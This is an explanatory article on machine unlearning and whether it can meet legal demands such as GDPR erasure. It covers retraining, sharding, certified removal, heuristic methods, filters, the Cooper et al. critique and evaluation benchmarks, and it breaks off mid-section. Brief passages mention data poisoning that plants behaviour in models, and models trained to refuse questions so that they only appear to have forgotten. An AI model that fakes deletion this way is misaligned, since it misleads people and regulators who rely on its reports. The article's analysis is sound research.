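# Can machine unlearning satisfy legal demands to delete data from AI models?

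## What does it mean to delete data from a trained model?

Machine unlearning is a branch of machine-learning research that looks for ways to make a trained AI model behave as if certain data had never been part of its training, or to stop it from producing certain content. Gert Cauwenberghs and Tomaso Poggio worked on the idea more than twenty years ago, under the name "decremental learning", for an early kind of classifier. According to *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Cooper et al., 2024), engineers and policymakers have proposed unlearning since about 2016 as a way to honour the European right to have one's personal data deleted. With generative AI, they began to propose it for copyright and safety complaints too.

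### One request, three places

Suppose a man described his illness on a web forum under his own name, and an AI company later collected the forum's pages to train a language model. He also has an account with the company's chatbot. He asks the company to erase everything it holds about him.

The account is the easy part to delete, because every copy of its data has a location. An engineer can look up the account's identifier in the database and delete the rows. The engineer then has to do the same in the backups, search indexes, caches and saved chatbot memories, which may be tedious. *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026) lists the last three among the places where information can survive.

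Someone can also remove the man's post from the training dataset, which is a huge collection of text, but finding it is harder because the text isn't sorted by person. Another user may have quoted him, a second site may have copied the page, and some posts may mention him only by a nickname. Bogen and colleagues describe the same problem with images, where a request might cover the family photograph or the street scene with the person in the background. The company has to decide which items to remove. Researchers call those items the forget set and the rest of the training data the retain set.

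The trained model has no such items. It consists of parameters (also called weights), the numbers that determine what it outputs, and no parameter belongs to a person or a post. The reason lies in how training produces them. The parameters start out random. The training program takes a piece of text, measures how badly the model predicts each next word, and shifts the parameters slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction. In its simplest form the step is

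$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta\,\nabla \ell(x_t;\theta_t)$$

where $\theta_t$ stands for all the parameters at step $t$, $x_t$ for the text, $\ell$ for the prediction error (the "loss") and $\eta$ for a small step size. The man's post caused one of these shifts. But the size and direction of that shift depended on where the parameters stood at the time, and so on all the text that came before. Every later shift then started from a position that his post had moved. To subtract his contribution, an engineer would need to know what all the later steps would have been without it, and the only general way to find out is to run them.

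Some very simple models allow one person's data to be subtracted exactly. If the "model" is the average of 50 salaries, you can remove one salary by multiplying the average by 50, subtracting that salary and dividing by 49. The result is exactly the average of the other 49. Nobody has a comparable formula for a neural network with billions of parameters.

Often only a faint statistical trace of the post survives in the model's parameters, but sometimes the model memorises the post, which means it stores the text closely enough that someone can make the model reproduce it.

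### What the right to erasure grants

The man's legal claim rests on Article 17 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied in the EU since 2018. Under the *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), to use its formal title, a controller (whoever decides why and how to process personal data) must erase a person's data "without undue delay" if one of six grounds applies:

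- the controller no longer needs the data for the purpose it had;
- the person has withdrawn consent, and the controller has no other legal ground;
- the person has objected, and the controller has no overriding legitimate grounds (an objection to direct marketing needs no such weighing);
- the processing was unlawful;
- EU or national law requires the erasure;
- the data came from a child's use of an online service.

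So the right is conditional. The man never gave the AI company consent, so he has none to withdraw. He would probably have to object or argue that the company had no lawful basis to collect his post.

Even where a ground for erasure exists, Article 17 does not apply to the extent that someone needs the data for freedom of expression and information, a legal duty or public task, public health, or legal claims. It also does not apply to archiving, research and statistics where erasure would make that work impossible or seriously impair it. A controller that has made the data public must also take reasonable steps to tell other controllers about the request. In deciding what is reasonable, it may take account of "available technology and the cost of implementation", an allowance that the text does not extend to the duty to erase.

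Article 12 of the regulation (*CHAPTER III Rights of the data subject*) gives the controller one month to report what it has done. The controller can take two more months if the complexity or number of requests makes that necessary, but it must explain the delay within the first month. If it refuses the request, it must give its reasons within a month and tell the person that they can complain to the regulator or go to court.

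Article 17 of the GDPR does not mention models. Machine-learning researchers have often assumed that it applies to a model's parameters as well as the dataset, but lawyers still dispute this. The GDPR's wording may change. On 21 October 2026, member states agreed their position on simplifying the data-protection rules, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). Negotiations with the European Parliament were still to come when White reported on the agreement a day later in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*.

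### The GenLaw workshops

Under the notice-and-takedown procedure in US copyright law, a platform removes a file once the rights holder complains. The *Report of the 1st Workshop on Generative AI and Law*, from the July 2023 meeting in Honolulu of GenLaw, a workshop series for machine-learning researchers and lawyers, distinguishes this procedure from machine unlearning. Cooper, Lee and colleagues wrote that a video site can remove a file, whereas training disperses the effect of each example throughout the model. Removing an example therefore requires either tracing and cancelling all its effects or retraining the entire model. They added that neither "impact" nor "removal" has a clear definition here, and that most unlearning methods were not yet feasible for deployed systems.

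Developers often fine-tune a finished model, which means training it further on a smaller dataset. Cooper and colleagues also warned that if this dataset resembles data already removed from the model, the removed data may in effect resurface. They called this speculation at the time, but pointed to findings that fine-tuning undoes other corrections to a model.

A year later the workshop included an invited talk on unlearning, *Machine Unlearning*, by Jagielski and Filippova (2024) of Google DeepMind. Grimmelmann's (2024) live notes, published as *GenLaw 2024*, show that the legal questions remained unsettled. Kimberly Mai of the UK's data protection regulator told the workshop that unlearning is very hard, which makes the right to erasure difficult to apply. On a later panel, the law professor Paul Ohm asked whether the right could map onto unlearning. One panellist saw no universal answer,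 since public figures and private people raise different considerations, and Ohm wondered whether a good output filter was what people really wanted. An audience member then asked whether working unlearning would satisfy the GDPR. Grimmelmann's notes record no direct answer, though the panellist Herbie Bradley remarked that unlearning might not be enough against highly adversarial users.

The erasure that Mai had in mind is removal, which ends the influence of chosen training data on a model's parameters. Ohm's filter is suppression, which makes chosen content less likely to reach users, whatever the parameters still hold. After removal, the man's post has no effect on the model, though the model might still infer his illness from other material. If his post is only suppressed, the model declines to discuss him, but a trace of the post may remain in the parameters. Bogen and colleagues base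 their case against unlearning as a general legal remedy on this distinction, which can also be used to classify the five main kinds of unlearning methods.

### Retraining from scratch

The most direct method is to remove the forget set from the training data and train a new model on the retain set. Researchers often call this the "gold standard" and judge other methods by how close they come to it.

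Its guarantee is easy to understand, because data that never entered training cannot have shaped the parameters. But the guarantee covers only the data in the forget set. If the company overlooked a copy of the man's post on another site, the new model has learned from the copy.

Training is partly random, for instance in the order of the examples, so two runs on identical data end with different parameters. This means there is no single retrained model for other methods to match. Xu and colleagues therefore define exact unlearning as producing each possible set of parameters with the same probability as retraining would. Matching a retrained model's answers on a finite list of test prompts is not enough to meet this definition.

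The obstacle to retraining is cost. In 2023 Cooper and colleagues put the cost of training one state-of-the-art model at hundreds of thousands or even millions of dollars, and training the leading models has become far more expensive since. Each retraining also discards the previous run. Bogen and colleagues consider the option of collecting deletion requests and retraining at intervals, but even a six-month interval would exceed the three-month maximum in Article 12.

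Retraining a language model produces a replacement and leaves the original unchanged. Only an organisation with the training data and enough computing power can do it. A firm that builds its product on Meta's Llama can download the model's parameters but not its training data, so it cannot retrain the model without Meta.

### Structural removal

If retraining everything costs too much, a developer can arrange the training so that deleting a record requires retraining only part of the system. The best-known scheme is SISA (sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated training), which Bourtoule and colleagues published in 2021. The developer divides the data into separate shards, trains one sub-model on each, and combines the sub-models' outputs, for example by a vote. The developer also divides each shard into slices and saves the sub-model's state before adding each new slice. To delete a record,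 the developer retrains the affected sub-model from the last state saved before the record's slice was added.

If the training data is split into 20 equal shards and the man's post is in the seventh, the engineer deletes the post and retrains only the seventh sub-model. That is 5% of the system, or less if each shard is also divided into slices. The guarantee is the same as for retraining from scratch, because the other nineteen sub-models were never trained on the post. This is why the literature often calls the approach exact unlearning.

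The saving shrinks quickly as deletions accumulate. If 30 records lie in shards at random, a given shard escapes all of them with probability $(19/20)^{30} \approx 0.21$. The expected number of shards that need retraining is

$$20\left(1-\left(\tfrac{19}{20}\right)^{30}\right)\approx 15.7$$

or about 16 of the 20. The company retrains nearly 80% of the system and saves about a fifth. If it handles the 30 requests one at a time, each costs 5%, and together they cost one and a half full training runs. The same arithmetic applies to a single person whose 30 posts lie scattered across the dataset, unless the developer sorted the data by person beforehand.

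More shards would help with this, but each sub-model would then learn from less data. In *Unlearning in LLMs*, Lizzo and Heck (2026) judge such schemes rarely practical for large language models because of the special training pipeline and extra storage. They also cite findings that sharding can make a model's outputs less fair to some groups. The developer has to choose the structure before training, and Bogen and colleagues give Llama 3 405B as an example of a model that can't be converted afterwards.

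### Certified removal

Certified removal drops the demand for an exact match with retraining and asks for a proof that the difference is small. Write $A$ for the training procedure, $D$ for the full dataset, $D_f$ for the forget set, $D_r$ for the retain set and $U$ for the unlearning procedure. $U$ achieves $(\varepsilon,\delta)$-certified removal if, for every set $S$ of possible models,

$$\Pr[U(A(D),D,D_f)\in S]\;\le\; e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[A(D_r)\in S]+\delta$$

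and if the same holds with the two probabilities exchanged. The left side describes the model that learned from everything and then went through unlearning, and the right side a model that never met the forget set. With $\varepsilon=\delta=0$ the two distributions coincide and the definition becomes that of exact unlearning.

Small values of $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ mean that unlearning must give nearly the same results as retraining. If $\varepsilon=0.1$ and retraining would produce a model with some property 20% of the time, unlearning may produce one at most about 22% of the time, plus $\delta$. At $\varepsilon=5$, the factor $e^{\varepsilon}$ is about 148, so the bound guarantees almost nothing. A company's claim of certified removal therefore means little unless it discloses its values of $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$.

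Chuan Guo and colleagues developed a method of this kind in 2020 for linear classifiers. It uses the curvature of the loss to estimate what the parameters would have been without the record, changes them to those values in one step, and relies on random noise from the original training to hide the remaining error. On a small model, this takes far less computation than retraining. But calculating the curvature exactly requires a table with one row and one column per parameter, or $10^{18}$ entries for a billion parameters. The proof also assumes that the loss has a single lowest point, which is not true of large neural networks.

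Bogen and colleagues find that almost all unlearning methods with proofs belong to older kinds of machine learning and do not carry over directly to generative AI. A developer can still use such a method where the assumptions behind its proof fail, and it may work reasonably well, but the certificate no longer holds. No existing large language model can be certified this way.

The definition resembles that of differential privacy, a way of training that limits how much any data can affect the result. But their purposes differ, because differential privacy sets a limit in advance and, as Xu and colleagues note, does not remove particular data in response to a later request.

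### Heuristic unlearning

Most methods for language models give up the proof as well. They train or edit the finished model a little further so that it seems to forget. The simplest is gradient ascent, which Jang and colleagues applied to language models in 2023. It runs ordinary training backwards on the forget set and raises the prediction error there. Because this also harms everything else the model can do, developers usually combine it with ordinary training on the retain set. They look for parameters that make the following quantity small:

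$$J(\theta)=-\lambda_f\,\mathbb{E}_{x\in D_f}[\ell(x;\theta)]+\lambda_r\,\mathbb{E}_{x\in D_r}[\ell(x;\theta)]$$

Here $\ell(x;\theta)=-\sum_t \log p_\theta(x_t\mid x_{<t})$ is the usual loss for a text $x$, and $\mathbb{E}$ denotes an average. The loss grows as the model assigns less probability to each next word. The coefficients $\lambda_f$ and $\lambda_r$ set the balance between forgetting and keeping. Some versions add a penalty for moving far from the original parameters.

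The first term causes trouble because it has no lower bound. As the probability of the man's post approaches zero, its loss grows without limit, so the procedure keeps lowering that probability long after the model has stopped producing the post, and the model's general language ability suffers. Lizzo and Heck call such methods notoriously unstable at scale.

Negative preference optimisation (NPO), which Zhang and colleagues proposed in 2024, keeps the direction of gradient ascent and adds a brake. It replaces the first term with

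$$L_{\mathrm{NPO}}(\theta)=\frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{x\in D_f}\left[\log\left(1+\left(\frac{p_\theta(x)}{p_0(x)}\right)^{\beta}\right)\right]$$

where $p_0$ is the probability under the original model and $\beta$ sets the strength of the brake. This loss cannot fall below zero. With $r$ for the ratio $p_\theta(x)/p_0(x)$, each example pushes on the parameters with weight $2r^\beta/(1+r^\beta)$. For $\beta=1$ the weight is 1 at the start and about 0.18 once the probability of the text has dropped to a tenth. As $\beta$ approaches zero the brake disappears and gradient ascent returns.

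In tests on TOFU, a benchmark of invented author profiles, NPO gave a Llama 2 model a better trade-off between forgetting and general ability than gradient ascent did. Xu and colleagues note that giving more weight to the retain set at first improved both general ability and forgetting, and made forgetting worse only beyond a certain point. So the two goals do not always conflict, and much depends on how a developer balances them.

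SCRUB, which Meghdad Kurmanji and colleagues introduced in 2023 for image classifiers, uses two copies of the model. One, the teacher, stays frozen. The other, the student, trains to agree with the teacher on the retain set and to disagree with it on the forget set:

$$\min_\theta\;\; \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{D_r}[d(x;\theta)]+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{D_r}[\ell(x;\theta)]-\mathbb{E}_{D_f}[d(x;\theta)]$$

Here $d(x;\theta)$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the student's predicted probabilities lie from the teacher's, and $\alpha$ and $\gamma$ are weights. Training alternates between steps that increase disagreement on the forget set and steps that repair performance on the retain set. A variant then returns to an earlier checkpoint where the error on the forget set is about what one would expect on unseen data, since an unnaturally high error can reveal that someone removed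 the record. Lizzo and Heck find that teacher–student methods for language models are flexible but resource-intensive at scale, because they usually need extra teacher models and outside data.

These methods are popular because a developer can apply them to an existing large language model. The developer needs access to the parameters, the forget set, usually a sample of the retain set, and a training run that is short compared with the original. The methods don't guarantee anything about what remains of the forget set's influence on the model.

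Researchers who propose heuristic methods usually call the result approximate unlearning, a confusing term because it also covers certified removal, where a proof limits the error of the approximation. Bogen and colleagues count only retraining, structural removal and methods with such a proof as removal. They class most unlearning methods for generative AI as suppression, and find that these have more in common with alignment, the further training by which developers steer how a model behaves. This seems right as a judgement about evidence, because "approximate" suggests a known distance from the retrained model, and heuristic methods come with no such figure. It is less clear that suppression is the right word if it implies that nothing has left the parameters. A heuristic update does change them and may have weakened the trace of the man's post a good deal, though nobody can determine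 how much from the procedure alone.

### Output filters

An output filter is software outside the model that checks each answer and blocks chosen content before the user sees it. It may be a plain list of names or a second model that classifies text. Some developers also filter users' questions, or begin every conversation with an instruction telling the model to avoid a subject. Bogen and colleagues consider such instructions generally imprecise.

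A filter leaves the model's parameters unchanged, so it only suppresses information, and it works only as well as it identifies the answers to block. A list that contains the man's name will miss an answer that identifies him by his town and profession, and it may block answers about someone else with the same name. Filtering can also conflict with the deletion request, since the company may have to keep the man's name on file to block it.

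A filter is cheap and works with any existing language model that a company runs on its own servers. The company could install one well within the month that Article 12 of the GDPR allows. But if the company publishes the model's parameters, anyone can download them and run the model without the filter.

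## Why do Cooper et al. say unlearning does not do what people think?

Other researchers cite the paper by Bogen and colleagues as "Cooper et al." because the conference version lists A. Feder Cooper first, while a longer version lists Miranda Bogen first. The 37 authors include computer scientists, lawyers and policy researchers. They posted the paper in December 2024 and revised it in October 2025. In December 2025 it appeared in the position paper track of NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. In that track, authors argue for a view and need not report new experiments.

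Research on unlearning was growing fast. Cooper et al. searched for papers on unlearning or model forgetting and found 810 by 4 December 2024, 428 of them from that year. They criticize researchers and policymakers for expecting unlearning to achieve both removal and suppression, and for assuming that success at one brings success at the other.

### Observed and latent information

The argument developed from an earlier paper, *Relearning what success means for machine unlearning*, in which Cooper, Choquette Choo and colleagues proposed first identifying what unlearning should target. Bogen and colleagues distinguish observed information, which appears in the training data, from latent information, which a model can infer or compose from patterns across that data.

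"Susan's phone number is 555-123-4567" is observed information if a training text contains it. But if one text mentions that Carlos is going to a party at Susan's house on Thursday, and another mentions that Susan lives in Philadelphia, a model can infer that Carlos will be in Philadelphia on Thursday, although no text contains that information. The inference may be false, since Carlos might join by video call. More complex cases include a concept such as Spiderman or an ability such as mathematical reasoning.

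An engineer can find the phone number in the dataset and delete it, but the dataset contains no such item for Carlos's whereabouts. Deleting the sentence about Susan's home helps only if the model can't learn where she lives from anything else.

### The five mismatches

Cooper et al. describe five mismatches between what people want from unlearning and what the methods do. The first is that suppressing information does not replace removing it, because another prompt may bring out any trace of the man's post that remains in the parameters. Where a law explicitly requires a company to take data out of training, they think methods that don't guarantee removal would probably not comply. Under other laws suppression may be enough, and it could matter whether the information comes out in ordinary use or only under an unusual, adversarial prompt.

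Removing data does not prevent a model from producing similar outputs. A model retrained without Susan's phone number could still generate it, because it has learned from many other phone numbers, though the digits would reveal little unless the model also connected them with Susan. CommonCanvas, an image generator trained only on pictures with Creative Commons licences, is a stronger example. Its training data contains no unlicensed, in-copyright images of Mickey Mouse, but it does contain people's own photographs from places such as Disney World. When asked for "Mickey Mouse", the model draws a figure that a court could find substantially similar to the character.

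A developer could respond by deleting more, but it is unclear where to stop. For example, a developer who wants a model to forget Spiderman may not know whether to delete photographs of people in Spiderman costumes too. Deleting everything about comic books, spiders and the colours red and blue might work, but it would also remove much that nobody wanted deleted.

The next mismatch is between a model and its outputs. Suppose the company retrains its model without the man's post, but the retain set contains posts by people of similar age and background with the same illness. When a user enters publicly known facts about the man and asks about his health, the model combines them with patterns it learned from the other posts and names the illness. Ilia Shumailov and colleagues describe a related effect they call "ununlearning", in which a user supplies the removed knowledge in the prompt and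 the model uses it as if it had never been removed.

Controlling a model's outputs also doesn't control how people use them, which matters most for safety. Someone with an incomplete recipe for a toxic molecule may need only one harmless detail about a chemical reaction to finish it. The formulas of some toxic molecules can be derived from high-school chemistry, so removing all the relevant knowledge from a model would mean removing high-school chemistry too.

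Finally, unlearning can damage content that nobody targeted. Removing a set of facts from the training data may change a model's answers about seemingly unrelated facts, and suppressing Spiderman may also suppress other superheroes in similar colours. Developers can't always predict these effects.

### Consequences for privacy

The first problem is deciding what belongs in the forget set, the data to be unlearned. US deletion laws tend to define a request by something concrete, such as the data attached to a user account, but that doesn't help much with a training dataset. For instance, deleting a family photograph at one woman's request also removes her brother's picture. Better search tools would find more pictures of her, but they wouldn't determine whether the family photograph counts as her data.

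Suppression has the opposite problem, because blocking information may mean keeping it, as with the list that holds the man's name. Bogen and colleagues recall that Facebook once asked people to upload their own intimate images so that it could recognise and remove copies on its platform. A filter for Spiderman likewise has to recognise him, which probably means someone trained it on pictures of him. Even if the developer removes Spiderman from the model, the filter still holds information about him.

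California's regulators count an inference about a consumer as personal information when a business uses it to build a profile. The company can delete any record it has stored of the man's inferred illness. But if the model can only infer the illness, there is no record to delete, and suppression is the more suitable remedy.

### Consequences for US copyright

US copyright law protects the expression in a work but not its ideas or facts, and courts ask whether an alleged copy is "substantially similar" to that expression. The tests are subjective and vary with the kind of work, so a colour scheme may matter in one picture but not in another. To train a model to avoid infringing outputs, a developer would need a formula that scores similarity as a court would, and none exists. A method that suppresses copies of one image of Mickey Mouse may fail to suppress copies of another.

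Fair use is a further difficulty. This defence permits some copying, depending on factors such as the purpose of the use and its effect on the market for the original. A parody of Spiderman may be lawful where a plain copy is not, but no unlearning method can separate the two. A filter blocks both, and removing the original from the training data may prevent the model from generating either.

If a model retrained without a work still produces similar output, that does not prove the work had no influence on the original output. Suppose an artist sues because a model has produced something close to her painting. She has to prove copying, and independent creation is a defence. The company retrains the model without the painting, gets much the same picture and argues that the painting cannot have been the cause. Bogen and colleagues call this reasoning tempting but incorrect. The remaining training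 data may still contain copies of the painting or works derived from it, and these may have shaped the picture.

The artist also can't rely on the retrained model drawing something quite different, because training is partly random and the difference may be due to chance. An expert could reduce the role of chance by training several models with the painting and several without it, then comparing how often each group produces a lookalike. But each model requires a full training run, and any copies of the painting in the retain set would still distort the comparison.

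### The recommendations

Cooper et al. still see a use for unlearning, but they want policymakers to treat it as one tool among several, alongside measures such as licences and acceptable-use rules. They ask researchers to test a method against a particular law instead of making general claims about compliance. They also want people to assess the whole system around a model. If a developer publishes the parameters, for example, whoever builds a product on them has to supply the filters.

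Cooper et al. warn against expecting a model that can do "everything but X". The computer scientist Ed Felten called the same expectation about computers the "Fallacy of the Almost-General-Purpose Computer". If a machine is flexible enough to be useful for almost everything, a small change can't make it incapable of one chosen thing.

Cooper et al. mainly advise judges and policymakers to decide what counts as reasonable best efforts in each setting. For example, a regulator might expect a company to remove specific data from the model and suppress related information in its outputs. If the company did both, the regulator would not seek massive fines just because an output still resembled the deleted data.

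This seems sensible where perfection is impossible, but Bogen and colleagues don't set a minimum, which is the hard part. A company could install a list of blocked names and call that its best effort. About half of them listed Google, Google DeepMind or Microsoft as an affiliation, and such companies would benefit from a lenient standard. That is a reason to have someone else write the standard, though it doesn't count against the argument about mismatches.

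### Which problems would better methods solve?

Better unlearning would not stop a model from generalising, a user from adding facts in the prompt, or people from misusing harmless answers. People can also misuse harmless information from a library. The risk of such misuse counts against the claim that unlearning makes a model safe, but it is hardly a reason not to use unlearning to honour a deletion request.

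The shortage of removal methods, by contrast, depends on present costs and training practices. *Unlearning at Scale* (2025) already pursues exact deletion in language models with billions of parameters. If such methods became cheap, a company would have little excuse for offering suppression where the law requires removal. Some of the collateral damage might also disappear, especially the damage that heuristic methods cause by changing parameters imprecisely.

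Bogen and colleagues think technical solutions are unlikely to improve significantly soon. That forecast is less certain than the rest of their argument. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026), a review of open problems, describes the accuracy of most unlearning methods as poorly understood and the fundamental limits as largely unknown. Most of the theory concerns models much simpler than today's.

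Later work has found that even perfect removal can expose the data that remains. According to *Protecting the Undeleted in Machine Unlearning* (2026), for some tasks, any method that meets the retraining standard lets an attacker who controls a few participants reconstruct nearly all the training data. For example, a company might publish the median salary of 101 people, including several high earners invented by an attacker. When the attacker has two of these deleted, the company correctly recalculates the median, which moves down to the next person's salary. Each further pair of deletions exposes the salary of another person who never requested a deletion.

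The result covers particular tasks, so a chatbot's training data would not necessarily leak in this way. But it does show that retraining without someone's data can harm other people's privacy. *Machine Unlearning as Private Retroactive Algorithms* (2026) uses this and related findings to argue that it is unclear what privacy the retraining standard provides.

### What if someone asks only for removal?

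If the man wants his post out of the model but doesn't mind what the model can infer from other sources, it isn't a failure if the retrained model still guesses his illness. Yoon, Jun and No (2026) defend this view in *Position*. They would reserve the term "machine unlearning" for removing the influence of a precisely specified forget set, with a retrained model as the standard of success. They would call everything else by other names, such as suppression, editing or refusal, and they count gradient ascent and negative preference optimisation as suppression.

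They cite Cooper et al. for the objection that a retrained model may produce the same answer from other data, and reply that this is "orthogonal" to the aim of unlearning. If the information also appears in the retain set, a correctly unlearned model should be able to give it. Bogen and colleagues concede something similar. They write that where the complaint is that a person never consented to the use of their data, later inferences may be unobjectionable if they rest on data that the company processed with proper consent.

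This resolves the objection about similar outputs, but choosing the forget set is still difficult. Yoon and colleagues take the forget set as given and describe the remaining data as authorised, which a company that has copied much of the web can't assume. If another user quoted the man's post, the quotation is still his personal data, and the request to erase "everything" covers it. A model retrained with the quotation would pass Yoon and colleagues' test even though the company had not done what he asked. So a request only for removal avoids the mismatch only if the company finds all the relevant data.

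Their definition can also require more than people expect. They imagine a company that trains its model on another firm's worked mathematical solutions without permission. If a model retrained without the solutions would be worse at mathematics, then a properly unlearned model must be worse too, even on problems that the solutions didn't cover. Some of the lost ability that looks like collateral damage is therefore a correct result of unlearning.

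*Efficient Unlearning with Privacy Guarantees* (2025) argues, by contrast, that the law does not require removal at all. Anonymised data is no longer personal data, so making the man unidentifiable would satisfy his right to erasure. The paper's method offers, among other guarantees, a form of k-anonymity, which hides each person in a group of at least k similar records. This would be enough only if regulators accepted that a model treated this way contained nothing that identifies him.

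### Unlearning and the EU AI Act

No paper replying directly to Cooper et al. seems to have appeared by December 2026. The nearest thing to a debate was a half-hour panel on 4 December 2025. NeurIPS's *Oral 4C Position Paper Panels* (2025) lists both Cooper and Bill Marino for it. In *Bridge the Gaps between Machine Unlearning and AI Regulation*, Marino, Kurmanji and Lane (2025) accept many of the criticisms but see better uses for unlearning in the AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence. They find six possible uses, counting only methods that change a model's parameters as unlearning, which excludes output filters.

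| Use under the AI Act | How to judge success | A main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Improving accuracy | Accuracy after unlearning | Finding the wrong or outdated examples |
| Reducing bias | Differences in results between groups | Unlearning cannot supply missing data |
| Resisting attacks that extract training data | Whether the attacks still work | Protecting one record can expose others |
| Undoing data poisoning (examples planted to corrupt a model) | Whether the planted behaviour disappears | Current methods mostly fail |
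| Preventing other harmful outputs | Tests of the behaviour in question | A broad concept has no clear forget set |
| Complying with copyright law | Similarity of outputs to protected works | Unlearning cannot undo unlawful training |

When a developer uses unlearning to improve accuracy, reduce bias or counter data poisoning, it wants the model to behave differently and can measure whether it does. Nobody has to prove that a particular person's record is gone from the parameters, so much of the criticism by Bogen and colleagues no longer applies. But unlearning then has to compete with every other way of getting the same behaviour. Marino and colleagues themselves consider differential privacy the better protection against attacks on training data, when a developer can still train the model with it.

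Marino and colleagues are more pessimistic about copyright. EU law lets rights holders opt their works out of text and data mining, and the AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to have a policy for respecting this. Marino and colleagues assume that a provider breaks the rule as soon as it trains on an opted-out work, and that later unlearning cannot cure the violation. Unlearning may still help prevent infringing outputs. They would like lawmakers to confirm whether their reading is right.

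Their paper makes a good case for unlearning as an engineering aid, but it deliberately leaves aside the right to erasure, so it doesn't help the man with the forum post.

### Which parts of privacy law can unlearning serve?

*Forget Me Not?* (Hutson, Whitney and Conrad, *Columbia Science and Technology Law Review*, 2026) examines the duties in privacy law one by one. Unlearning helps least with duties that apply before training. If a company collected data unlawfully, unlearning may stop further use, but the collection remains unlawful and the company may keep some of the benefit. Unlearning likewise doesn't undo past breaches of the rules that a company should collect only the data it needs and use it only for its stated purpose. An email provider that trained a chatbot on its customers' messages could unlearn them afterwards, but it would already have used them for the wrong purpose.

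When someone exercises the right to correct false data, the developer usually has to teach the model the correct fact as well as make it forget the false one, because the model may still make mistakes after forgetting. Unlearning fits best where a person asks for erasure, objects to the processing or withdraws consent, because the company can stop using that person's data without destroying the whole model. Hutson and colleagues think regulators might accept a reasonable effort with the best available methods, but expect they would not if the model could still produce the person's exact home address.

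Hutson and colleagues propose combining methods. A company would use exact or certified unlearning for legally significant requests, cheaper methods for local repairs, filters to keep the information from resurfacing, and differential privacy during training. Exact or certified unlearning is the weak point, since they admit that current techniques struggle with the largest models. In discussing suppression, they also wrongly claim that reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, leaves the parameters unchanged. It does change them, but with no guarantee that the data's influence is gone.

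They also raise two practical problems that a better algorithm might not solve. If the company has already used its model to train a smaller one, unlearning in the original does not change the smaller model. The man also has no way to check what happened. The company could show him that his record is gone from a database, but with most current unlearning methods he would have to take its word.

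## Can anyone show that a model has forgotten?

Suppose the company tells the man with the forum post that it has unlearned the post. It could support this claim by showing that the model no longer answers questions about his illness, or that a statistical test can't distinguish his post from posts the model wasn't trained on. It could also show that the model behaves like one retrained without the post, or that later changes to the model don't restore the post. A company can have any one of these kinds of evidence without the others.

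### Answers that disappear

The easiest evidence to collect is a list of questions the model used to answer and now doesn't. *LLM Unlearning Benchmarks are Weak Measures of Progress* (Thaker, Hu and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 72 unlearning papers from 2024 and found that 82% judged success with one set of questions about the material to be forgotten and another about the rest.

Such a list shows only how the model responds to those questions. A developer can train the model to say "I don't know" while the post still affects its parameters. Yoon and colleagues add that fewer correct answers are not always better, since even a retrained model might sometimes guess a common illness correctly.

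Two benchmarks from 2024 included a retrained model for this reason. TOFU, by Pratyush Maini and colleagues, has 4,000 questions and answers about 200 invented authors. Researchers fine-tune a model on all of them and then try to make it forget 2, 10 or 20 authors. To compute the main score, they take the ratio between the probabilities the model assigns to correct and wrong answers, then test whether these ratios have the same distribution as in a model never trained on those authors.

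MUSE, by Weijia Shi and colleagues, tests unlearning on news articles and Harry Potter books. It measures whether the model still reproduces the text, whether it can still answer questions about it, whether anyone can tell that the text was in the training data, and whether the model remains useful. It also measures how well methods handle larger amounts of text to forget and repeated deletion requests. According to *FAME* (2025), most methods tested on MUSE only partly reduced memorisation and considerably harmed performance on the retained data.

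Later work found several faults in both benchmarks and in how people used them:

- Some researchers ran TOFU without the retrained model and simply counted wrong answers as forgetting, according to Yoon and colleagues. MUSE itself uses the retrained model to judge privacy leakage, but treats lower scores for text and facts as better without a similar comparison.
- TOFU only puts direct questions to the model. *K-Bench* (2026) points out that a model can score well by refusing, even if the information is recoverable in some other way.
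- Thaker and colleagues found that small, harmless changes to popular benchmarks could bring out "forgotten" facts or spoil answers that the model should have kept. Questions that involved both forgotten and retained material caused particular trouble.
- The facts in MUSE's documents may also appear elsewhere in the training data, as *LUME* (2025) notes.

TOFU also has a less obvious flaw. In *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a model older than the benchmark on multiple-choice questions about some of the invented authors. The model became better at questions about the other authors, whom it had never encountered. The invented facts evidently share patterns, so knowing about the retained authors helps a model guess the answers about the forgotten ones.

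### Membership inference

Membership inference uses a model's behaviour to estimate whether a given record was in its training data. It usually relies on the model's prediction error, or loss, which tends to be lower on text the model was trained on. To check a deletion, an evaluator scores the records the model was meant to forget and a comparison group of unseen records, then measures how well the scores distinguish the two groups.

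The usual measure of how well a test separates forgotten records from unseen ones is the area under the curve (AUC). It is the probability that a randomly chosen forgotten record scores higher than a randomly chosen unseen one. An AUC of 0.5 means the test does no better than chance. An AUC near 0 is as bad as one near 1, because a test that almost always ranks the records the wrong way round can be reversed to tell them apart. Too much forgetting, which a variant of SCRUB tries to avoid, can therefore also make forgotten records identifiable.

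*OpenUnlearning* (Dorna, Mekala and colleagues, 2025) assessed 12 measures of whether a model has forgotten. The researchers trained 30 models on the facts about TOFU's forgotten authors and 30 without them, then checked how well each measure could tell the two groups apart. Three of the four membership tests did so with an AUC of 0.92 or 0.93, but they did poorly when the researchers compressed unlearned models or trained them again on the forgotten data. Their combined scores for withstanding these changes were between 0.48 and 0.57, where 1 is best. The most reliable measure, based on how much of a text the model must be given before it can complete the rest, scored 0.79. A membership test that recognises knowledge well can therefore still indicate that a model has forgotten, then give a different result once someone compresses the model.

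### A test that rejects a real deletion

The choice of comparison group can also make a membership test misleading. *Deletion You Can Check* (Gulati and Wunder, 2026) examined this using two small language models, of about 1 and 1.5 billion parameters, and two text collections, ArxivMIA (abstracts of scientific papers) and BookMIA (excerpts from books). In each run, Gulati and Wunder fine-tuned a model on 1,000 records, 200 of which were to be forgotten. They then started again from the original model and fine-tuned it on only the other 800.

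This second model had never been fine-tuned on the 200 records, so a sound test should find nothing and give an AUC near 0.5. Gulati and Wunder accepted anything from 0.45 to 0.55. The averages over three runs were:

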